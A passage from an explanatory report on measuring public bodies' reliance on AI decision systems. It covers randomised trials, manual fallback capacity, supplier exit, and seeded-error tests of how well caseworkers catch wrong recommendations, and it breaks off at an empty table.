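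The effects in this county faded over time, although workers seemed to consult the score more often. The researchers offer two explanations. Workers may have learned to disregard the score, in which case its influence had declined. Or they may have learned its patterns and begun to apply them without looking at it. A test that withheld the score would then find little influence, even though the system had changed every worker's judgment and passed on its errors. Repeating the test every year and including new staff, who have not yet learned the patterns, would help to show which explanation is right.

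### The limits of withholding

Randomly withholding a system's output means that two people with the same facts may be treated differently by chance. In Dane County, Harvard's ethics board approved the experiment, and the judge kept the final say and all the usual information. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that leaving the final say with a human makes the design feasible where the law requires a human decision. Letting the system decide alone for a random group is often not feasible, and Grimon and Mills found it legally and practically impossible in child protection. If a rule requires officials to consult a system, an authority would have to change the rule before withholding the output.

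Withholding the score can also do harm if the system works. Colorado children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than the comparison group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the estimate is right, withholding the score harmed children in the comparison group, though nobody could have known that without the trial. The county made the score available for everyone when the trial ended.

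The case for withholding recommendations is strongest when a system is new, because the comparison group gets the service that existed before. In an office that has used a system for years, withholding them sends claims to caseworkers who may be out of practice. The invented office could leave out urgent claims and reveal the recommendation after the caseworker has decided but before the letter goes out. The log would keep the unaided decision, and somebody could still correct a serious mistake.

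Another way round the problem is to give every case a recommendation and vary its source. In Switzerland, placement officers assign refugees to cantons. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a trial in which half the cases, chosen at random, received an algorithm's recommendation, based on where employment would be highest. The others received a recommendation from the existing method, which picked a canton at random within the quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind they had, so officers could not treat the two kinds differently. The trial measures the algorithm's effect compared with the existing method, and the result would be valid even if officers accepted every recommendation. Because every case had a recommendation, the trial cannot show whether officers could place people without one.

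### Cases that nobody opens

Some systems choose which cases officials look at. They influence decisions partly by leaving cases out, and officials form no view of those cases that could be compared with the system's output. Leaving a case out can have serious consequences. Grimon and Mills calculate that, among California children whom investigators first confirmed as maltreated between 2014 and 2019, most had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

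To measure this, an authority examines a random sample of the cases the system did not select. Suppose the invented office's fraud model flags 6,000 of the 120,000 claims it scores each year and lets the other 114,000 through. Investigators examine 600 of those at random and find 12, or 2%, that the office should not have paid as claimed. This suggests about 2,300 such claims a year. The range is wide, roughly 1,200 to 4,000, because the sample turned up so few. The office would have decided all of these claims differently if somebody had examined them.

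Investigators should receive these claims mixed with flagged ones and without the score, or they may check them less thoroughly. The office can pay the sampled claims first and check them afterwards. If investigation is too intrusive to impose at random, as it may be in child protection, an authority can look for records that exist whether or not it opened a case, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital data.

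The sample shows what the office misses compared with opening every claim, which it would never have the resources to do. A more realistic comparison is with 6,000 claims that investigators choose themselves. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report an experiment of this kind at Senegal's tax authority, where inspectors selected half the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the rest. The algorithm's audits uncovered 47% less evasion, and inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. An authority should therefore count the selected cases that officials don't pursue before it attributes the whole list to the system.

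### Who can settle an outcome

All these methods compare decisions with and without a system. Moon and Boudreaux instead examine who has the power to decide. Their model counts the groups whose members can together settle an outcome, whatever everyone else wants. It also tracks how these groups are distributed, and the size and membership of the smallest ones, meaning those that could no longer settle the outcome if they lost any member.

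A hypothetical appeals panel has three members, A, B and C, and decides by majority, so any two can settle an appeal. The table shows what happens as AI systems S and T take over.

| Panel (invented) | Smallest groups able to settle an appeal | Size | Membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | AB, AC, BC | 2 | All human |
| Two people and one voting system | AB, AS, BS | 2 | One all-human group, two mixed |
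| One person and two voting systems | AS, AT, ST | 2 | Two mixed groups, one with no human |
| Three people, two of whom always follow S | S | 1 | No human |

In the first three rows the size stays at two while the membership changes, so tracking size alone would miss the shift. In the last row S settles every appeal, although three people still vote. This matches the end state Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which a single smallest group decides everything. A human panel that must be unanimous also has only one such group, ABC, so the number of groups is of little use without knowing who belongs to them.

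Control of the options is harder to see. Suppose the panel may choose among five remedies, but its software displays only the two it ranks highest. The members vote freely between those two, and every deciding group is human, but the software has already excluded the other three. Boudreaux told RAND that such control would be practically invisible, because people would not know about the missing options. The panel could measure it much as the office measures its fraud model, by displaying all five remedies in a random sample of appeals and counting how often members choose one that the software would have hidden.

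The model also covers decisions that several people share, where individual switch rates can mislead. When a three-member panel decides by majority, one member's switch to the system's recommendation changes the outcome if the panel would otherwise have rejected it two to one, but not if all three would have rejected it. A panel should therefore test its joint decision with and without the system, as well as each member's vote.

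The model does not give the number of decisions that change. A caseworker in the invented office can settle a claim alone, so the smallest group is still one human, as it was before the system arrived, even though the system changes 12% of decisions. Whether a panel belongs in the first row or the last depends on how its members behave, which cannot be learned from the voting rules. Members who give way in 80% of disagreements fit neither row exactly. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in the deciding groups for high-stakes matters. The panel in the last row would pass such a requirement if officials checked only the voting rules.

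## Testing whether the work could be done without the system

A system can change few decisions and still save most of the time staff would spend on them. In the invented benefits office, the recommendations change about 12% of decisions, but they also cut the time per claim from 60 minutes to 15. If the office lost the system, its first problem would be the extra time each claim took. An estimate of the system's influence on decisions does not measure that loss, so the office also has to test its fallback, which is another way of deciding the same cases when the system is unavailable or cannot be trusted.

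### Another model, a simpler program, or people

An authority could replace a system with another supplier's model, with a simpler program that applies written rules, or with people. A second supplier helps if the first goes bankrupt, raises its prices or refuses to continue, but not if a court forbids the authority to use such models for these decisions or if the available models share a weakness. Even after a smooth change of supplier, the authority still cannot decide without a model.

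Rule-based programs and people reduce dependence on AI itself. A rule-based program would still belong in the inventory, but officials can read its rules, keep their own copy and run it without the original supplier. People can do the work without any decision software if there are enough of them and they know how.

A classification by Jonathan Shelby of Oxford University separates these options to some extent. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, wrote for financial firms, which British regulators require to identify their important services and keep each one running through "severe but plausible" disruption. He argues that firms check whether an AI system is accurate, fair and documented, but often neglect to ask whether the service would survive its loss. He sorts systems into three classes:

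- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or a rules engine, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** no workable fallback exists, so losing the system means losing the service.

Combining these classes with how critical the system is to the service gives four tiers.

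| Tier | Which systems | What Shelby recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Assurance from the provider, exit and continuity plans, attention from the board, and work to make the system replaceable |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for working without the system, and regular rehearsal of the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Containment, and a watch for the system spreading into critical services |
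| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

Tier 2 is too broad for measuring dependence on AI because it includes both systems that only another model could replace and systems whose work trained staff could take over next week. An authority using the tiers should record which substitute it would rely on.

Shelby's most useful warning is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Manual work counts as a fallback only if the organisation has staff who can still do the job unaided and who practise often enough to stay able to do it. Otherwise the system is irreducible, even if the plan includes a manual fallback. He imagines a firm whose chatbot answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre behind it. If the firm later cuts the contact centre to save money, the chatbot moves from Tier 2 towards Tier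 1, even though its software hasn't changed. His examples are stylised, and he acknowledges that the classes rest on judgement and need finer measurement.

### What changes when the law requires a decision

A benefits office has a legal duty to decide every claim, and claimants cannot apply elsewhere. If the office loses its decision system, the claims it cannot decide have to wait, and the length of the queue becomes the main measure of harm. A lender that loses its credit model, by contrast, can usually pause new applications, and applicants can try another lender.

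The duty also affects which services count as critical. A firm may rank a service by its importance to customers and markets, but a public body cannot treat a benefit as unimportant just because few people receive it. It also has fewer substitutes to choose from. The law may reserve decisions to particular officials, so the body cannot hire a contractor to make them, and procurement rules slow the purchase of another system. But it may be able to borrow staff from other departments, make provisional payments or ask a minister to extend a deadline.

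British financial regulators expect firms to set impact tolerances. A benefits office not covered by such rules would have to set its own, either as the longest delay or as the largest fall in quality that the service may suffer. The sensible starting points are the legal deadline and how long claimants can manage without the money. Managers should choose the figure before they know how much work the office can do manually, or they may choose one that the office can already meet.

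### Calculating manual capacity

Suppose the invented office decides that no more than 5,000 claims, half a month's intake, may be waiting at once. Its manual capacity is the number of caseworkers times their monthly hours, divided by the hours that each claim takes:

20 × 130 ÷ 1 = 2,600 claims a month.

Working by hand, the office's 20 caseworkers can process 130 claims each a month, or 2,600 in total, which is 26% of the 10,000 that arrive. The backlog therefore grows by 7,400 a month. If no claims are waiting at the start, it passes the office's tolerance of 5,000 after 5,000 ÷ 7,400 of a month, or about 20 days. Processing every claim by hand would take 10,000 ÷ 130, or 77 caseworkers, 57 more than the office employs.

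Some partial remedies gain time:

| Response in the invented office | Claims decided a month | Monthly growth in backlog | Days until 5,000 are waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 caseworkers, normal hours | 2,600 | 7,400 | 20 |
| 20 caseworkers, 20% overtime | 3,120 | 6,880 | 22 |
| 20 more caseworkers on loan | 5,200 | 4,800 | 31 |
| A rule-based program for simple claims | 6,767 | 3,233 | 46 |
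| 77 caseworkers | 10,000 | 0 | Never |

The fourth row assumes that written rules can pick out half of all claims as simple, and that a caseworker can confirm each of those in 10 minutes. The simple claims then take 833 hours a month, leaving 1,767 hours for the 5,000 harder ones. Sorting claims this way more than doubles the time before the office exceeds its tolerance, but people with complicated claims would make up the entire queue. The row for borrowed staff optimistically assumes that they arrive on the first day and already know the benefit.

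Recovery takes far longer than the outage. With the system back, the 20 caseworkers can decide 10,400 claims a month, only 400 more than arrive, so clearing a backlog of 5,000 would take twelve and a half months. Each day without the system requires about 18 days of catching up. The office can work out this ratio in advance by dividing the monthly growth in the backlog during an outage by the spare monthly capacity afterward.

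A limit on the number of waiting claims can also allow large differences in delay. The last of 5,000 people in the queue would wait about two weeks if the system had just returned, but nearly two months if caseworkers were still deciding by hand. The office would do better to set a second limit on the number of days people wait.

On these figures, the recommendation system is degradable for outages of less than 20 days. For longer outages it is irreducible, unless a replacement could arrive within 20 days. An inventory should therefore state the length of outage for which each class holds. The office could more easily do without its fraud model. Caseworkers could keep deciding claims and none would go on hold, but the office might pay more claims that it should have refused. A tolerance expressed only as delay would leave out the cost of those payments.

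### Checking skills, records and powers

The 60-minute figure is the least reliable number in the calculation and may be out of date. The office can update it by timing caseworkers as they decide closed claims without the recommendation, after experienced reviewers have agreed on the right outcome for each.

Suppose 8 of the 20 caseworkers decided claims before the system existed and the other 12 joined later. Each caseworker receives ten old claims. The longer-serving group averages 60 minutes a claim and gets 75 of 80 right, while the newer group averages 90 minutes and gets 102 of 120 right. The test takes 260 hours, more than two months of the office's spare time.

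Each group could then decide 1,040 claims a month by hand, a total of 2,080, or 21% of the intake. About 220 of those decisions would be wrong. The office would pass its tolerance in 19 days, only slightly sooner than before, but deciding every claim by hand would now take 97 caseworkers instead of 77. Ten claims are too few to judge any individual, and the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the system. Even so, managers would learn that their old estimate was too favourable and that the gap will probably widen as the eight leave.

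Practice is the obvious remedy, and it takes less time than might be expected. If every month each caseworker decided five randomly chosen claims before seeing the recommendation, those 100 claims would take an extra 75 hours in total, which the office can spare. They would also provide data on how much the recommendations influence decisions. The office would have to repeat the test to learn whether five claims a month is enough to keep the skill.

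Caseworkers need access to the case file as well as knowledge of the law. The system may receive claim forms, extract the facts and display them on the screen that everyone uses, so an outage could block access to the evidence as well as the recommendation. The office should check that staff can reach the original documents by another route, that the written guidance reflects the current rules, and that someone can still write a decision letter that gives reasons.

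An office also needs to know what its staff are legally allowed to do. Before an emergency, a lawyer can establish whether a rule obliges caseworkers to consult the system, whether borrowed officials may sign decisions and see claimants' records, and who may pay urgent claims first or make provisional payments. Otherwise, the office could have enough capable people but be unable to use them.

### Running the exercise

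All of this remains an estimate until the office switches the recommendations off and times the work. If all 20 caseworkers worked unaided for one ordinary day, they would have about 124 hours and would decide about 124 claims while 476 arrived, leaving a backlog of 352 that would take most of a month to clear. Four caseworkers working unaided for a week would use the same number of hours. The office would learn more about tiredness and difficult claims this way, but less about whether its managers can reorganise the whole queue.

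Observers should record the time per claim, the decisions, the questions caseworkers ask one another and each time someone looks for a missing tool. Before the letters go out, a reviewer compares the decisions with the system's recommendations so that mistakes made during the exercise do not harm claimants. The office also has to block other AI tools for the day, because if caseworkers paste claims into a chatbot, the exercise will measure how they work with a different AI tool instead of without one.

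Announcing the date gives staff time to reread the rules and find the old forms, so an announced exercise shows the best the office can do. A surprise exercise is closer to a real failure but more disruptive, and an office that has never tried either should probably begin with the announced one. Neither can show how the office would cope in the third week of an outage, when overtime has worn people down and the hardest claims have piled up, so a result of 26% on one day is better read as an upper limit for a long outage.

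Shelby wants organisations to treat a fictional fallback as a finding of the highest importance. The organisation should then move the system into another tier. If the invented office wrote "revert to manual processing" in its continuity plan and the exercise showed 21%, the plan would need to state how long manual processing lasts and what the office does on day 20.

### The time and cost of changing supplier

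The authority can estimate how many months a change of supplier would take by adding up the time needed for each task. Suppose the invented office needs five months to run a competition and sign a contract, three to connect and test the new system, and one to run it alongside the old one. If the old system became unavailable on the first day, nine months of manual work would leave a backlog of 66,600 claims. Avoiding that backlog would take 57 extra caseworkers for nine months, or 513 months of pay, which could easily exceed the price of the software.

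If the old system kept running throughout, there would be no backlog. The most important contract term is therefore how long the supplier must continue the service after either side gives notice. A three-month period would leave the office with a six-month gap and 44,400 waiting claims.

A replacement system can be tested by running old claims through it and comparing its answers with the decisions in the files. Claims that caseworkers decided unaided make a better test set, because the old system changed about 12% of the decisions in the files and a replacement could score well by repeating the old system's mistakes. This is another reason to keep having caseworkers decide some claims unaided.

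Contracts and design can shorten the process. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that a state treat commercial models as replaceable parts inside a structure it controls. Every model would deliver its results in a common format, and the state would decide when to accept a new version or return to an old one, and what to do if no model is available. Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests of the design. A common format saves some engineering work, but a new model makes different errors from the old one, so the authority still has to test it and retrain staff.

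As a related safeguard, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive required departments using proprietary systems to obtain and keep every released version of the software. Such a copy could be valuable if the supplier failed and the program ran on the department's own computers. It is less useful for a large model that the supplier runs on its own machines, because the department may receive only the software that connects to the model.

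An office planning its exit can also overlook a provider that several of its suppliers share. The invented office bought its two systems from different companies, but both might build on the same underlying model, as might a third product that drafts letters. Shelby recommends adding up everything that rests on one provider, because each use may look minor but losing them all at once would not be. He notes that no single organisation can see how many others depend on the same provider. If a provider withdrew from a whole country, all the affected benefits offices would be looking for temporary staff and new suppliers at once.

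### Withdrawals and outages that have happened

A public body can lose an AI system to a legal challenge as well as to a technical failure. Britain's Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications and maintained, when challenged in court, that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. *When is a decision automated?*, a legal analysis, recounts that the Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool and review it, before the court could hear the case. An authority in that position still has to allocate applications without the tool. Records of waiting times and refusal rates before and after the withdrawal would show how much the authority had relied on it, so an authority should start keeping them as soon as someone brings a legal challenge.

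A dispute between a supplier and a government over how a system may be used can also put its future in government in doubt, even if the system has not failed technically. In July 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for the US Department of Defense. By March 2026 the two were publicly disputing the company's restrictions, particularly those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the press reports that Wei and Shu draw on, the Pentagon began treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

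Wei and Shu use the dispute to explain more broadly how suppliers can affect what a state is able to do. A supplier may restrict certain uses, change the model, withdraw or reprice the service, or hide how it works. Officials may also gradually adapt their practice to what the product permits. None of this requires bad intentions. Wei and Shu propose testing whether the work could continue if one supplier changed its policy, ended its service or lost its certification. The test also fits a benefits office, although its stakes and secrecy differ from those in the military setting they discuss.

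Technical faults tend to be less dramatic. When a fault hid the risk score from the afternoon child protection teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the teams made their decisions without it. Losing such advice may change which families an authority investigates, but the meetings can continue. Losing a system that saves three-quarters of the time on each case would disrupt the work more, because each case would take four times as long. The inventory should identify such systems.

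### Canada's continuity rule

Canada's directive on automated decision-making has required departments to prepare for the loss of a system, but it is unclear whether it still does. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2021 text called for contingency systems or processes. By 2023, the directive instead required recovery strategies and continuity plans, but only at the top two of its four impact levels.

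The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments use to find a system's impact level. It scores matters such as the type of decision, its effect on people and the data involved. A system can score low on all of them and still be the only way that a department gets through its work. For example, the Government of Canada's published assessment of a machine-learning system for employment insurance workloads lists "None" under continuity management.

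In autumn 2024 officials proposed dropping the requirement because, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), it duplicated the government's general security policy. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from that November, omitted both the clause and the matching row in the table of requirements.

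The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Button Newsletter reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The summary of the amendments in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* covers transparency, accountability, testing and consistency with other policies, but does not mention continuity.

The clause numbering is weak evidence that the continuity requirement survived. In the 2023 text, three clauses, on training, continuity and security, stood between the clauses on gender-based analysis and legal advice. The draft dropped the continuity clause. The October 2025 version of the assessment tool places gender-based analysis at 6.3.8 and legal advice at 6.3.12, which again leaves room for three clauses, though one could be a new clause on another subject. An auditor who wants to rely on the requirement can first check clause 6.3.10 of the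 directive in force, where it would be if the old order has held.

Federal bodies have a general continuity duty in any case. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* cites mandatory procedures under a separate directive on security management. Relying on general rules lets departments maintain one set of plans instead of two that may conflict. But planners may then concentrate on restoring the software, and even an excellent recovery plan may not help a caseworker decide a claim while the system is down. Auditors can examine technical recovery and business continuity separately. The Government of Canada (2022) published an audit of IT continuity that covered technical recovery plans for automated claims processing in employment insurance, but left out business continuity plans because an earlier audit had dealt with them.

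### When the system stays available but becomes less accurate

Shelby considers gradual loss of accuracy a more characteristic failure of AI than an outage. Accuracy can fall when the applicants change or the provider alters the underlying model, even though the system still returns answers on time and in the right format. In his example, a firm begins lending to a new kind of customer, and its credit model makes worse decisions while every measure of availability stays normal. Engineers call it a "grey failure" when a component is neither working properly nor plainly broken.

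An impact tolerance for an AI decision system therefore needs a limit on errors as well as on delay. Suppose the system's recommendations at the invented office are normally right for 95% of claims, and the office decides to treat the system as failed if that share falls to 90%. Such a fall would add 500 wrong recommendations a month without lengthening the queue.

To watch for this, the office can run a fixed set of old claims with known answers through the system every month, as Shelby also recommends. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the provider has altered something. But a fixed set cannot show whether new claimants differ from old ones, so the office also needs recent cases. It could use the 100 claims that caseworkers decide unaided each month, provided an experienced reviewer settles the cases where caseworker and system disagree. This check would still miss errors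 that the caseworker and the system both make.

At 95% accuracy, the office should expect about 5 wrong recommendations in the 100, and at 90% about 10. If it investigates whenever it finds 10 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in three years. If accuracy really falls to 90%, the office has a 55% chance of investigating in any given month and about a 91% chance of doing so within three months. By then, it could have received 1,500 more wrong recommendations than usual. A larger sample would detect the fall sooner but would take more hours than the office has.

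Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder when a provider runs the model on its own machines and can change it without notice. The contract can require the provider to give warning of each new version and keep the old one available for a period, so that the office can test the new version before switching to it.

Once the invented office detects the problem, it can either keep using a system that gives 1,000 wrong recommendations a month or switch it off and leave 7,400 claims undecided. An office with 77 capable caseworkers could switch the system off the same day. The invented office would probably keep it running, perhaps with written rules for simple claims and closer checks on refusals, and would then depend on its caseworkers to catch the errors.

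## Measuring how far officials check the outputs

When an office keeps using a system that makes mistakes, its officials are the first people who can stop those mistakes from reaching the public. Case records give some evidence of how carefully officials check, but the office cannot tell from records alone how many errors get through, because a missed error looks the same in the log as a sound recommendation that an official accepted. To estimate that number, the office has to plant errors and count how many its staff find.

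### What case records show

The override rate is the easiest figure to extract. In the hypothetical benefits office it is 3%, but the office should check how its software counts overrides. A caseworker who disagrees with a recommendation may change inputs and rerun the claim until the recommendation changes, and a log that keeps only the latest output will record this as agreement. The office should also count overrides that turn a refusal into a payment separately from those that do the reverse, because they affect claimants very differently.

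Average time per case can hide large differences between cases. Claims in the invented office take 15 minutes on average, but the log might record 4 minutes each for 4,000 of the month's claims and about 22 minutes each for the other 6,000. If reading the evidence for a typical claim takes at least 8 minutes, caseworkers cannot have read all the evidence for most of the 4-minute claims. Some of those will be simple claims with a single payslip, so the office should compare times within one kind of claim. Long times are weak evidence of careful checking, because the clock keeps running while a caseworker answers the phone.

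Some logs also record whether the caseworker opened the original documents. If nobody opened them for 3,500 of the 4,000 quick claims, even an attentive caseworker would have seen only the wrong figure when the system misread a payslip in one of those claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A record of opened documents is weak evidence that they do, since people can open a file without reading it, and staff who learn that the office counts clicks will probably click more.

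When an office assigns claims at random, large differences between officials' override rates are hard to attribute to the claims themselves. If 20 caseworkers each handle about 500 claims a month and the override rate is 3%, each would override 15 on average, and chance alone would leave nearly all of them between 7 and 23. If one overrides 2 and another 40, they are applying different standards to the same system. The one with 40 is not necessarily the better checker, and a reviewer would have to reread some of both caseworkers' claims to find out.

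Disagreeing with a system often takes more work than agreeing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) mentions places that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, including Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score in child protection. Such rules may prevent careless overrides, but they also discourage justified ones. If each override in the invented office takes 20 minutes to document, 300 more overrides a month would use all 100 of its spare hours. The office could reduce the difference in effort by also asking for a short written reason for a random sample of agreements.

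The meaning of an override depends on what officials can see. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines published documents on the system Canada's immigration department uses to triage temporary resident visa applications. The department's impact assessment describes override logging, although it notes that many of its supporting materials are not public. It also says that officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. If officers cannot see the analysis, comparing their decisions with the system's output would measure how often two separate judgments differ, but it would not show whether officers can spot a faulty analysis.

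Canada may now require federal departments to record when officials override automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive required departments to document automated decisions but did not mention cases where officials departed from them. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft proposed a new clause, 6.3.3, under which departments would document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to identify and correct problems. The Secretariat's overview of the review listed the proposal among protections for people with disabilities and described its purpose as documenting system failures.

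It is unclear whether the final text kept the draft's clause on overrides. The Government of Canada's summary of the June 2025 amendments does not mention overrides. As with the continuity rule, the clause numbers in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance offer only a hint. They leave room for two new clauses between monitoring and gender-based analysis, where the draft would have added only the one on overrides. An auditor should therefore check clause 6.3.3 of the directive in force. The draft also treats overrides only as evidence about the system. A department whose officials never overrode the system would have had nothing to record, even though its checks might be the weakest.

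### What a low override rate can mean

Two offices could each report an override rate of 3% but miss very different numbers of wrong recommendations. In the first, the system is wrong on 2.2% of claims, and caseworkers catch 90% of the wrong recommendations. In the second, the system is wrong on 8.3%, and caseworkers catch 25%. Caseworkers in both offices also mistakenly override 1% of the sound recommendations. If each office handles 120,000 claims a year, about 270 wrong recommendations would pass review in the first and 7,500 in the second.

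Published override rates are mostly old and vary widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The questionnaire is unlikely to have suited more than 99% of the people who answered it. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme the following year.

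In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that officials disagreed with RisCanvi in 3.2% of cases. The system was still in use in 2024, when the research organisation Eticas published an audit of it.

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. A 2022 Eticas audit found that police kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so this figure doesn't show how often they thought it was too high. The Spanish government introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the 95% figure may not apply to it.

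American judges depart from recommendations far more often. In the two bail trials described earlier, judges who saw the score went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and just over half in Utah. Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that officials are checking well, either. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often detain defendants despite a recommendation to release them, which has raised detention rates.

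According to Green, European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner warn in their guidance that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. Very high agreement is a good reason to investigate, but a minimum override rate would be a poor target because officials could easily meet it by overriding sound recommendations.

### Designing a seeded-error test

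A seeded-error test places known wrong outputs among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the weapon was not real.

The errors should resemble those the system makes. Reversing sound recommendations would produce absurd ones, such as a refusal for someone who plainly qualifies, and caseworkers would catch too many. The invented office can take better errors from the 100 claims a month that its caseworkers decide unaided. After ten months it has 1,000 closed claims with checked answers, including perhaps 50 to 80 that the system got wrong.

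To reach 200 errors, the office can add claims from successful appeals and complaints. It can also alter one fact in a closed claim, for instance by entering a claimant's pay before tax where the rules require pay after tax. The mix should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, in proportions close to those the office finds in practice. Errors found through appeals may be easier to spot than errors that nobody has noticed.

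Caseworkers may know that a test is under way, but they should not know which claims are part of it. The test claims need ordinary reference numbers, recent dates and the usual untidy attachments, and should arrive through the normal queue. No caseworker should receive a claim they originally decided. In the invented office, each caseworker gets 50 test claims over twelve weeks, 10 with a wrong recommendation and 40 with a sound one. Each week they see about four test claims and about 115 real ones.

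The test errors need to be rare because people search harder when they expect to find something. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking claim files is a different task, but an office that made half its test recommendations wrong would risk a similar effect and probably overestimate how well its caseworkers check real claims.

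The catch rate is more precise when more errors are seeded. If caseworkers catch a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 errors, 6 with 200 and 3 with 800. The full test of 1,000 claims takes 250 hours, nearly all the office's spare time over the twelve weeks, so the office would have to pay overtime or suspend the monthly unaided claims.

The test must not cause anyone to lose money. The safest method is to use closed claims with the identifying details changed, and to program the payment system to block any letter or payment with a test reference number. A small team outside the caseworkers' unit keeps the list of test claims. If a caseworker tries to call the claimant, the number on the file should reach that team. The office must also keep the test claims out of its published statistics and any data the supplier uses to retrain the system.

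If an office can only run the test on live claims, it should leave out urgent ones and hold every decision letter until the team has restored the true recommendation and a caseworker has reviewed the claim again. A claimant may still wait a day longer, so closed claims are better wherever the software allows them.

The office should tell staff in advance that it will not use the results for discipline. Individual results would be unreliable anyway. If each caseworker saw 10 errors and the average catch rate were 25%, about one caseworker in 20 would catch none by chance.

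### Sensitivity and caution

In the invented office's test, caseworkers override 50 of the 200 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 800 sound ones. Their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they override, is 25%. Their false-alarm rate, the share of sound recommendations they override, is 1%.

A catch rate can be low because caseworkers cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, or because they can but are reluctant to override them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that recommendations vary in how suspicious they look to the caseworker, that wrong ones look more suspicious on average, and that the caseworker overrides any recommendation whose suspiciousness exceeds some threshold. In the simplest version, suspiciousness follows a normal curve for both wrong and sound recommendations, with the same spread.

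Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Caution is the height of the threshold above the midpoint between them. If z(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *x* of the area below it, then:

sensitivity = z(0.25) − z(0.01) = −0.674 + 2.326 = 1.65

caution = −½ × [z(0.25) + z(0.01)] = −½ × (−0.674 − 2.326) = 1.50

A sensitivity of zero would mean that caseworkers override wrong and sound recommendations equally often. A caution of zero would mean that they are as likely to miss a wrong recommendation as to override a sound one. The invented office's caseworkers can partly tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, but they override only when a recommendation looks very suspicious. If either rate is zero for a single caseworker, z(0) is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count before calculating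 the rates.

### From the test to live claims

The office can combine the test results with its ordinary override rate to estimate how often the live system is wrong. Let *p* be the share of live recommendations that are wrong. Caseworkers override 25% of those and 1% of the rest, and together these make up the 3% in the log:

0.25*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.03

This gives *p* = 0.02 ÷ 0.24, or about 8.3%. Out of 10,000 recommendations a month, about 833 would be wrong. Caseworkers would catch 208 of these and let 625 through, or 7,500 a year, counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. They would also override 92 sound recommendations a month, so nearly a third of their overrides would be mistakes.

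Given sampling error alone, the true share of wrong recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%, and the number that pass review could be roughly 4,000 to 11,000 a year. Much of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is based on only 8 overrides. An experienced reviewer could check that rate by rereading 60 of a month's 300 overrides, which would take about 60 hours. If the estimate is right, about 42 of the 60 should be justified.

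The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption:

| Share of real errors that caseworkers catch (invented office) | Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations passing review each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15%, if real errors are harder to spot | 14.3% | About 14,600 |
| 25%, if they are equally hard | 8.3% | 7,500 |
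| 40%, if they are easier | 5.1% | About 3,700 |

The monthly unaided claims can help the office decide between these rows. The office had assumed its system was right on about 95% of claims, which would fit the bottom row. If the unaided claims still support that figure, the seeded errors were probably harder than real ones, and the office should lower its estimate. But the unaided claims don't reveal shared errors, so the true error rate could still be higher than 5%. An auditor would do best to report both estimates and explain why they differ.

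The test can also show what would reduce the number of wrong decisions. The next table compares the current caseworkers with two alternatives, assuming each time that 8.3% of recommendations are wrong:

| Caseworkers (invented) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Caution | Override rate | Wrong decisions per 10,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
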